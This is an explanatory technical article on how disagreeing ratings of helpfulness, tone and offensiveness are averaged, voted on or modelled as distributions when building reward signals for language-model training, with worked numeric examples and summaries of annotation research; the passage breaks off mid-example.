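# Averaging or modeling rater disagreement on subjective criteria in AI reward signals

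## How several ratings of one response become a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, it writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. For mathematics and programming, a short script can often compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. No such script exists for helpfulness, tone or offensiveness, so the reward has to start from somebody's judgment, and developers often collect several judgments of the same response.

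Raters often disagree about the same response. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses on five qualities. The ratings of a given response varied in 85.3% of cases, even though each response had only about three raters. Even a one-point difference counted as variation, and the prompts came from collections on bias and harmful requests, so ratings of ordinary chat would probably vary less. When ratings differ, a training pipeline can average them or keep the whole set.

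### Collecting the ratings

A rater is a person or model that scores a response. A criterion is one quality the rater scores, such as tone. Raters usually use a five-point scale, often called a Likert scale. In the study by Ali and colleagues, it ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset from such scores. About 1,000 people in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales, coded 0 to 4. Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per response.

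The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such pairs, four raters judged each pair. They could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. With comparisons, raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but the response they prefer may still be poor. Scores can be converted into comparisons by subtraction. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a gap of 1 point between two HelpSteer2 scores as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. Comparisons can't be converted back into scores, because a preference for one response over another doesn't show how good either one is.

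A language model can also rate responses, and researchers then call it a judge. It receives the prompt, the response and an instruction to grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini score responses from 1 to 10 and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. Judges are cheap enough to grade every response that a model writes during training. Each query returns one score, so ratings can disagree only when the developer queries several judges, or the same judge several times.

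### Combining criteria and raters

Five raters scoring one response on five criteria produce 25 scores. The pipeline has to combine these scores across criteria and raters into a single reward.

For the criteria, developers use a rubric: a list of criteria, each with a weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the total weight, which makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics:

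reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each s is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Their system gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes negative weights for undesirable features, and a response earns those points by avoiding those features.

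When verdicts on several criteria are added up, different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion weighted 1.0, an important one weighted 0.7 and an optional one weighted 0.3. A response that meets only the essential criterion gets 1.0/2.0, or 0.5. A response that meets only the other two gets (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0, which is also 0.5. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to rubric sums for this reason in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Averaging over raters has the same property, since different patterns of ratings can have the same average.

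Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, and this variant did best. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, it improved on rubric-free scoring by up to 31% in relative terms. Part of that gain may come from fitting one particular judge, because the same model, gpt-4o-mini, graded the responses both in training and in that test. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is smaller but less likely to come from such fitting.

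Scores from different raters are commonly combined by taking the mean or by majority vote, which keeps the rating that most raters gave. If every rater scores every criterion, and scores are combined across raters and across criteria using weighted averages with fixed weights, the order of these two steps does not affect the result. The order can matter when raters are combined by vote. Suppose three raters give pass-or-fail verdicts on two equally weighted criteria. One rater passes both, another passes only criterion 1, and the third passes only criterion 2. Voting on each criterion first passes both, for a reward of 1. Averaging each rater's verdicts first gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the majority vote gives a reward of 0.5.

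### Where the combined score goes

The policy, the language model being trained, keeps writing new responses that no person has rated. Developers therefore often train a separate reward model to predict from the text how good a response is. Wang and colleagues added a layer to an existing language model to output five numbers, one for each HelpSteer2 criterion. They trained the model to minimize the squared difference between those numbers and the scores in the dataset.

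Comparisons call for a different loss. The usual one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which links the rewards r_A and r_B of two responses to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, these rewards can rank responses to one prompt but can't be meaningfully compared across prompts. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers normally combine the raters' labels by majority vote before either kind of training.

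A pipeline can also skip the reward model and use a judge's score directly as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the policy, had a judge score them, and passed the scores to the training algorithm.

The scores can also determine which examples are used for training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applies to mathematics problems, the model writes many answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones. For tone, a minimum score would have to replace the check for correctness. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses, and the ratings determine which response in each pair is preferred. Training then raises the probability of that response relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

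Disagreement can be used to filter the data. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings of each response and kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped any prompt where the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Quality control as a whole removed roughly half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness (a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of that rise, but removing ratings that disagree automatically raises agreement too. If five raters score a response's helpfulness as 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the three closest scores are either 0, 0, 2 or 2, 4, 4. Both sets pass the 2-point check, so a response that split its raters enters the dataset as one they more or less agreed on. Wang and colleagues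 acknowledge that raters can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding of the task, and they chose the threshold as a compromise between noise and lost data.

### What the training algorithm receives

Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of a scalar reward, which is one number per response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which *RubricArmor* lists as common algorithms, all do this. PPO trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without that network by comparing responses with one another.

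For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the policy and obtains a reward for each. It then computes the advantage of every response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four responses with rewards 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the 4-point response more likely and the 2-point response less likely, and it neither encourages nor discourages the two 3-point responses. Dividing by the standard deviation tends to stabilize training, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), though later variants of the algorithm handle this step differently.

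The standard deviation in the formula measures how far apart the rewards of different responses are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls it the group's disagreement, meaning that the responses earned different rewards. The calculation does not include how much raters disagreed about any one response. If the reward is the mean rating, five raters who all chose 3 produce the same input as five whose ratings varied widely but averaged 3.

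### Spread as error or as information

Averaging makes most sense if a response has one true quality and each rating is that quality plus some error. The errors then partly cancel, so more raters give a better estimate. The alternative is to model the distribution of ratings by keeping the share of raters who gave each one. This approach treats the spread as a fact about the response, on the view that people with different tastes can judge it differently without anyone being wrong.

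This alternative grew out of research on annotation, the labeling of text and images to train machine-learning systems. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two highlighted terms. Workers all agreed about a sentence that names antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. They split between "treats" and "prevents" on another sentence, which says that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War and that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. That sentence is unclear about how antibiotics relate to the disease. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal". They listed seven myths of annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement means bad data.

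Aroyo and Welty recorded how many workers chose each relation instead of assigning a single label. For one sentence, eight workers chose "is a", two chose "causes" and one chose each of three other relations. The distribution stabilized at around 15 workers per sentence, though they expected this number to vary with the subject. A five-point scale may need fewer raters because it has fewer options than their list of relations, but the three to five raters in a dataset like HelpSteer2 still give only a rough picture of any distribution. Aroyo and Welty also did not treat all disagreement as informative. They considered a worker low quality if that worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not agree with any other individual worker either.

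Six years later, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to testing models in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They proposed comparing a model's predicted probabilities with the full distribution of human labels (a soft label) rather than with one supposedly correct answer. Other researchers wanted to test only on examples where annotators agree, but they thought this hides what the task is really like.

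The same year, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed the name "data perspectivism" for this approach in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In its weak form, researchers collect many labels per example and then reduce them to one, while in its strong form they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 37 works in this line in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, most of them on subjective matters such as offensive language. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes the movement as a paradigm change in how the field collects data. In practice, perspectivist annotation means collecting and releasing each rater's judgment. HelpSteer2 at first came out with one combined score per criterion, which is at most weak perspectivism, but Zhang and colleagues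 later released the individual ratings.

A classifier of offensive language can report that 60% of readers would take offense and leave its users to decide how to use that figure, but GRPO takes one number per response. A pipeline that keeps the distribution of ratings therefore still needs a rule for turning it into a single reward. If that rule is the mean, the policy receives much the same reward as it would under plain averaging. Keeping the distribution changes the training only if some step, whether that rule or a filter, uses more than the mean.

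### Three responses and five raters

Suppose five raters score the tone of three responses to the same prompt, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Response | Ratings of tone | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 |

If the reward is the mean rating, C gets the highest reward, although one rater gave it the lowest possible score. A and B tie, even though all five raters found A middling, while two thought B's tone was excellent and two thought it was very poor. B is a contested response, meaning that its ratings are widely spread or split into opposed groups. Should A and B get the same reward?

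## Why raters disagree about helpfulness, tone and offensiveness

Whether responses A and B should get the same reward depends on why raters gave B scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. If the two raters who gave it a 1 clicked through without reading, B is probably better than its mean suggests. If they read it carefully and disliked its jokes, the split reflects a real difference in how people react to B, and careful raters would split in much the same way.

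### How often raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference, so a split between slight preferences doesn't count. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

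The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since only the MultiPref raters themselves marked which preferences were significant. Both are well below the 85.3% reported by Ali and colleagues, who counted any difference.

Agreement between raters was low in both datasets. Quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers reported a much higher 0.791, but that was after filtering, and Zhang and colleagues undid that filtering. The 0.791 also measures agreement on helpfulness scores, while the 0.389 measures agreement on preferences between two responses.

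### What the disagreements are about

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then tested the list by labeling 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
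|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
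| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters also differ in aesthetic taste. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", where both responses were nonsense verse and raters liked different ones. An underspecified prompt can be read in two ways. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command.

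Disagreements about refusals are the most closely related to offensiveness. For example, raters disagreed when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one response rejected the idea while the other listed some. They also disagreed about pairs in which both responses refused, because refusals differ in how they address the user. The table has no separate category for tone, but tone probably contributes to several of the listed categories, especially aesthetic taste and the comparison of two refusals.

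The last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, not mistakes by the raters. A rater may miss an invented fact, which is a rating error, or may notice it and think it matters little, which is a judgment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The table supports the second claim better than the first. The researchers assigned causes by examining the examples, and most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so they could easily have attributed a careless click to verbosity. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for each pair (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), and the samples are too small to conclude much from the gap between 38% and 44%.

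### Detailed rubrics leave much of the disagreement in place

Raters can disagree even with a detailed rubric, so vague instructions are not the only cause. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had 15 native Korean speakers score responses to 90 prompts about Korean culture on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters had a scoring rubric, a reference answer that deserved a 5 and half an hour of training, and they had to justify each score. Two raters scored each response. Their scores matched 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time and differed by two or more points about 17% of the time. They agreed most often on the worst responses and least often on the best.

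Son and colleagues had no comparison group without a rubric, so the rubric may well have reduced disagreement, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining disagreement looks like carelessness. The raters behind the large gaps had often given identical scores to several responses in very little time, or had spent more than 1,000 seconds on one response, when the average was about 150.

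More detailed rules can also raise agreement but make the ratings less useful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at UCLA classified television programs by violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

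Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends partly on what the developer asked for. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) reviews work that separates prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply a policy set by someone else, such as a company's definition of hate speech, and a rater who departs from it has made a mistake. Under descriptive guidelines, raters report their own view. Raters can't tell from a rubric item like "the tone is appropriate" whether they should apply a policy or report their own view.

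### Small gaps and opposed groups

When raters disagree, their scores may differ slightly around a middle value or fall into two groups far apart. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines individual ratings from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref for these patterns. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, scored from 0 to 4, the highest and lowest ratings were at least 2 points apart for 43.49% of responses. The ratings formed separated clusters for 28.20% of responses, and 24.34% received both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness, which sounds more objective, were almost the same (41.99%, 27.79% and 24.24%).

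In MultiPref, raters favored opposite responses overall on 45.64% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a smaller share, 39%, as diverging, as expected from their definition, which leaves out pairs with only slight preferences. The judgments formed separate clusters on 37.23% of pairs.

Wang, He and colleagues take this as evidence of structured disagreement. But with three to five raters, ordinary error can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a response deserves a 2, and each rater gives it a 2 half the time, a 1 a quarter of the time and a 3 a quarter of the time. The scores from three such raters will include both a 1 and a 3 for 28% of responses, and the scores from four will do so for 43%, even though the raters all hold the same opinion. A range of 2 points is therefore weak evidence that raters belong to opposed groups.

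Wang, He and colleagues make a better argument by comparing criteria. MultiPref's raters agreed completely about harmlessness on 87.11% of examples. If carelessness alone explained their disagreement on other criteria, they would have disagreed more about harmlessness too. But many of those pairs probably contain two plainly harmless responses, which leaves little to disagree about. The high figure therefore doesn't show that people agree on whether a borderline response is offensive, and the refusal rows in the table above suggest that they often don't.

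### Telling an error from a difference of view

Researchers usually separate random from systematic disagreement, a distinction that *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) traces to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Random disagreement comes from slips, while systematic disagreement comes from features of the text or the rater. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists fatigue and momentary inattention as sources of random disagreement. The systematic sources it lists include ambiguous instructions as well as raters' stable biases, so raters can disagree systematically even when they share the same values.

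The most direct test is to have the same person rate the same response again after a delay. Treat a rating as the sum of the response's general quality, this rater's lasting view of it and a momentary error. Two ratings by one person then differ only in the errors, while ratings by two people differ in their views as well:

average squared difference, same rater = 2 × error variance

average squared difference, different raters = 2 × (error variance + view variance)

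If the first average is 0.5 and the second is 2, the error variance is 0.25 and the view variance is 0.75. Lasting differences between raters would then account for three quarters of the disagreement. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that raters don't remember their first answer.

Experiments in which people rate the same items twice have found them fairly consistent with themselves. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people judged images again after five months. A rater's old and new scores had a correlation of 0.788, while the correlation between different raters was 0.673. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw 24 pairs again in reversed order, they gave the same overall score to 16 and never changed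 it by more than one point. Neither task involved helpfulness or tone, where people may be less sure of their own opinion.

Another approach estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. The classic model, by Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that every item has one true label. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability that this rater reports one label when another is true. The algorithm starts from a first guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the tables. It then uses the tables to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. At each pass it computes

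P(true label is k) ∝ (share of items with label k) × (product over raters of the probability that each would report the label they did if k were true)

The Dawid-Skene model is useful against careless raters, because their labels are about equally likely whatever the true label is and so hardly change the result. It handles minority tastes badly. If four of five raters enjoy informal answers and the fifth dislikes them, the model will treat the majority view as correct and assign the fifth rater a high error rate. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) classes Dawid-Skene as a model of label noise and contrasts such models with a subjective model, which treats every label as a valid judgment. Real ratings of tone probably contain both errors and differences of view, so each model is wrong about part of the data.

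Raters' skill can help explain disagreement on individual items. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) distinguishes items on which skilled raters make fewer errors from ambiguous items on which everyone does equally badly. If the best raters agree on an item and the others don't, the disagreement is more likely to come from error.

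Researchers can also look for patterns in who disagrees with whom, since random mistakes are unlikely to produce them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variance in labels into parts due to item difficulty, each rater's habits and interactions between raters. In its case study, the raters' stable tendencies mattered more than ambiguous items, and certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. Ali and colleagues found that disagreement can also follow demographic lines. The absence of a demographic pattern is weaker evidence that disagreement is random, because people of the same age and background can differ in how much they like a chatty answer.

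A developer can also ask raters to check their labels for errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labeled whether one sentence follows from another and explained their choices. They later checked their own explanations and one another's. Raters identified their own errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) and rejected another rater's label on 258 (51.6%). The items all came from a collection with mixed labels, so these rates would be lower in ordinary data, but they still show that much apparent disagreement can be error. For tone, rejection by other raters would be weaker evidence of error, because one person can reject another's taste.

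Kraus and Kroll start from the task instead of the rater, using Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's scale of three kinds of content. Manifest content is observable on the surface, like the number of words in a document, and disagreement about it is an error. Latent pattern content allows clear guidelines but has some real ambiguity, as when an image could show either of two things. Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, for instance to decide whether a remark is sexist. For the second and third kinds, Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement and analyze it.

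On this scale, the criterion "the response is under 200 words" is manifest, while tone and offensiveness are mostly projective. Helpfulness is harder to place because a rater who calls a response unhelpful may have found a factual mistake or may just prefer shorter answers.

Kraus and Kroll don't want to keep every rating of a projective criterion, because some of the disagreement is still noise. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies to reduce it. The television study illustrates why they also warn against defining vague concepts exhaustively. A developer can use their framework to decide how to treat a criterion, but not to tell whether the two people who gave response B a 1 were paying attention.

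### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

All of these methods assume that raters have a view and at worst misreport it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They draw on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on constructed preferences found that people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

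Preference datasets rarely contain repeat ratings by the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues approximated them with pairs of ratings that one person gave to very similar items. They drew these pairs from PRISM, which contains scores for model responses, and PluriHarms, which contains scores for how harmful a prompt is. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where they had to accept looser matches, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

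In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One rater saw "Hello" answered with an offer of help three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures such as misreading, and only 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

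This objection applies to both averaging and modeling disagreement. One person gave all three "Hello" scores, which were 10, 50 and 100. The mean is 53, which doesn't match any opinion that person held. Modeling the distribution would do no better, because the spread would make the response look contested.

It is less clear how much of the data has this problem. The 44 cases were selected because the scores differed, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The same rater's scores were less than 15 points apart on four fifths of the similar pairs in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

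Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from how inconsistency is measured. A rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point gap, so a filter for inconsistency would keep severe raters and remove lenient ones even if both groups were equally sure of their views. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

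Raters may also interpret a criterion differently, which repeat ratings don't reveal. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their scores will then differ even if each rater is perfectly consistent. The remedy is to rewrite the criterion, perhaps as three separate ones, before deciding how to combine the scores.

### More than one acceptable answer

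Raters can also appear to disagree because they have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge responses to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70.1%), the participant accepted more than one response. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

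Their main result is that on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each won approval from two or more of the three judges. This gives no sign that participants agreed on which responses were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The 70.1% doesn't depend on agreement between people, but the instructions said that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged participants to accept more.

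Two raters who find both responses acceptable may pick opposite ones when forced to choose, and an analyst would then count them as disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref figure is partly protected against this because raters could choose a tie and slight preferences were excluded.

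## What an averaged score computes and what it discards

Most pipelines that combine scores take the mean, and there are good reasons to do so. Suppose ratings of a response vary around its average with variance σ², and each rater's deviation is independent of the others'. The mean of n ratings then varies much less:

variance of the mean = σ² / n

If independent ratings each have a variance of 1, the mean of five has a variance of 0.2, so its typical error falls from 1 point to about 0.45. Each further halving of the error takes four times as many raters. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), which studies noisy labels in classification, finds that a majority vote also greatly reduces the share of wrong labels if there are enough raters and each makes few mistakes. For example, if each rater independently gets a pass-or-fail verdict wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five raters gets it wrong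 about 6% of the time.

The formula also holds when raters differ in taste. If they are a random sample of users, their mean rating estimates how much users like the response on average, and adding raters improves the estimate. Averaging can't remove an error all the raters share, such as overrating long answers, because the raters' deviations are not independent in that case.

The mean also reflects how strongly raters feel. A rater who hates a response lowers its mean more than a rater who mildly dislikes it, whereas in a vote both count equally against it.

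### Training on every rating or on the mean

A developer could skip the averaging and train a reward model on every individual rating. If the model predicts one number per response and the loss is squared error, it will learn the same thing from the ratings as from their means. To see why, let f be the model's prediction, r₁ to rₙ the ratings and m their mean. Each error splits into two parts, f − rᵢ = (f − m) + (m − rᵢ). Squaring this and adding over the raters gives

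Σ(f − rᵢ)² = n(f − m)² + 2(f − m)Σ(m − rᵢ) + Σ(m − rᵢ)²

The differences m − rᵢ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears:

Σ(f − rᵢ)² = n(f − m)² + Σ(rᵢ − m)²

The last term doesn't contain f, so training can't change it. Response B has ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 and a mean of 3. If the model predicts 4, its squared errors are 9, 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 21. The right-hand side gives 5 × (4 − 3)² + 16, which is also 21. Response A, which all five raters scored 3, gives 5 × (4 − 3)² + 0. The first term, the only one the model can reduce, is the same for A and B, so both responses move the prediction toward 3 equally. B's 16 measures how much its raters disagreed, and it has no effect on what the model learns.

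Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a model that fits ratings by least squares likewise learns each response's average over all raters. Their proof assumes the model can give every response its own value. The identity above doesn't need this assumption, because the constant drops out for any f that a network can produce. Individual ratings make each training step noisier with small random batches, but the minimum of the loss stays in the same place.

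This limits what a developer gains from releasing or buying individual ratings. For example, the HelpSteer2 reward model minimizes squared error, so training it on the individual ratings would not enable it to predict which responses divided the raters.

The equivalence depends on the loss. With absolute error, the best single prediction for a set of ratings is their median. Response C has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, so the best prediction is 4 when training on the individual ratings but 3.4 when training on their mean. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the usual loss is log loss, and training on every verdict is equivalent to training on the share of raters who chose "pass". Majority voting loses information, because a response that 60% of raters passed gets the same label as one that everybody passed. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) find that training on all the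 labels makes it easier to get a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate. It also needs less data, provided that the model can capture how raters choose their labels. If it can't, aggregated labels may be the safer choice, since learning from them is slower but more robust.

Training on individual ratings also gives more weight to responses with more raters, because the identity multiplies each response's error by n. A response with five ratings counts five thirds as much as one with three. HelpSteer2 collected extra ratings for responses on which the first three raters disagreed, so training on all the collected ratings would have given those responses extra weight, which the developer may not have intended. Averaging first and then weighting all responses equally removes this effect, as does dividing each rating's loss by n.

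Equal weights aren't always better, though. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives weights for a related problem, estimating a model's squared error from items with different numbers of annotators. Weights proportional to the number of annotators are best when most of the uncertainty comes from having few annotators per item, while equal weights are best when most of it comes from differences between items.

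Rounding loses information too. If a dataset stores means as whole numbers, C's 3.4 becomes 3, and C looks exactly like A and B.

### Mean against majority

The mean and the majority vote treat the three example responses differently.

| Response | Ratings | Mean | Majority vote | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | tie between 1 and 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
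| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 | 1.44 |

The majority vote for C is 4 whether the rater who gave it a 1 found the tone insulting or agreed with everyone else. That one rating lowers the mean from 4 to 3.4, while a 3 would have lowered it only to 3.8. If the 1 was a careless click, discarding it was right. If the rater noticed a slur that the others missed, the mean at least reflects a problem, though C still has the highest mean of the three.

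Voting works less well for B. Two raters gave it a 1 and two gave it a 5, so its score depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the middle rater had given a 1 or a 5 instead, that score would have won the vote, while the mean would have moved by only 0.4.

Neither rule separates A from B by how much the raters agreed. Twelve different combinations of five ratings have a mean of 3, from five 3s to B's even split. The mean also discards who gave each rating. If the two people who disliked B also disliked every other joke in the dataset, their low ratings reflect a stable taste, but you can only see this if the data links ratings to raters.

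### Why order matters in a rubric

The order of averaging, which is harmless when all raters share one set of weights, matters once raters have their own. Suppose two raters score a response on tone and completeness:

| | Weight on tone | Score for tone | Weight on completeness | Score for completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
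| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ? |

Averaging the two totals gives 0.8. Averaging the weights and scores first, and then applying the rubric, gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The gap comes from a general fact about averages:

mean of (weight × score) = mean weight × mean score + covariance of weight and score

The covariance is positive here because each rater gave the high score to the criterion they care about most. It is 0.15 for each criterion, and the two together account for the missing 0.3. If the raters swap scores, so that rater 1 finds the tone poor and the answer complete and rater 2 finds the reverse, both totals fall to 0.2, because each rater now gives the low score to the criterion they care about most. Averaging the weights and scores first still gives 0.5, so that method gives the same score to a response that satisfies both raters and one that disappoints both.

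Averaging the totals is better if the reward should estimate how satisfied people are by their own standards. A developer who wants to enforce one standard should set the weights centrally, in which case the order of averaging and weighting doesn't matter.

Voting can produce a sharper conflict. Suppose a response must pass three criteria, and each of three raters fails it on a different one:

| | Tone | Completeness | Accuracy | Passes all three? |
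|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | fail | pass | pass | no |
| Rater 2 | pass | fail | pass | no |
| Rater 3 | pass | pass | fail | no |

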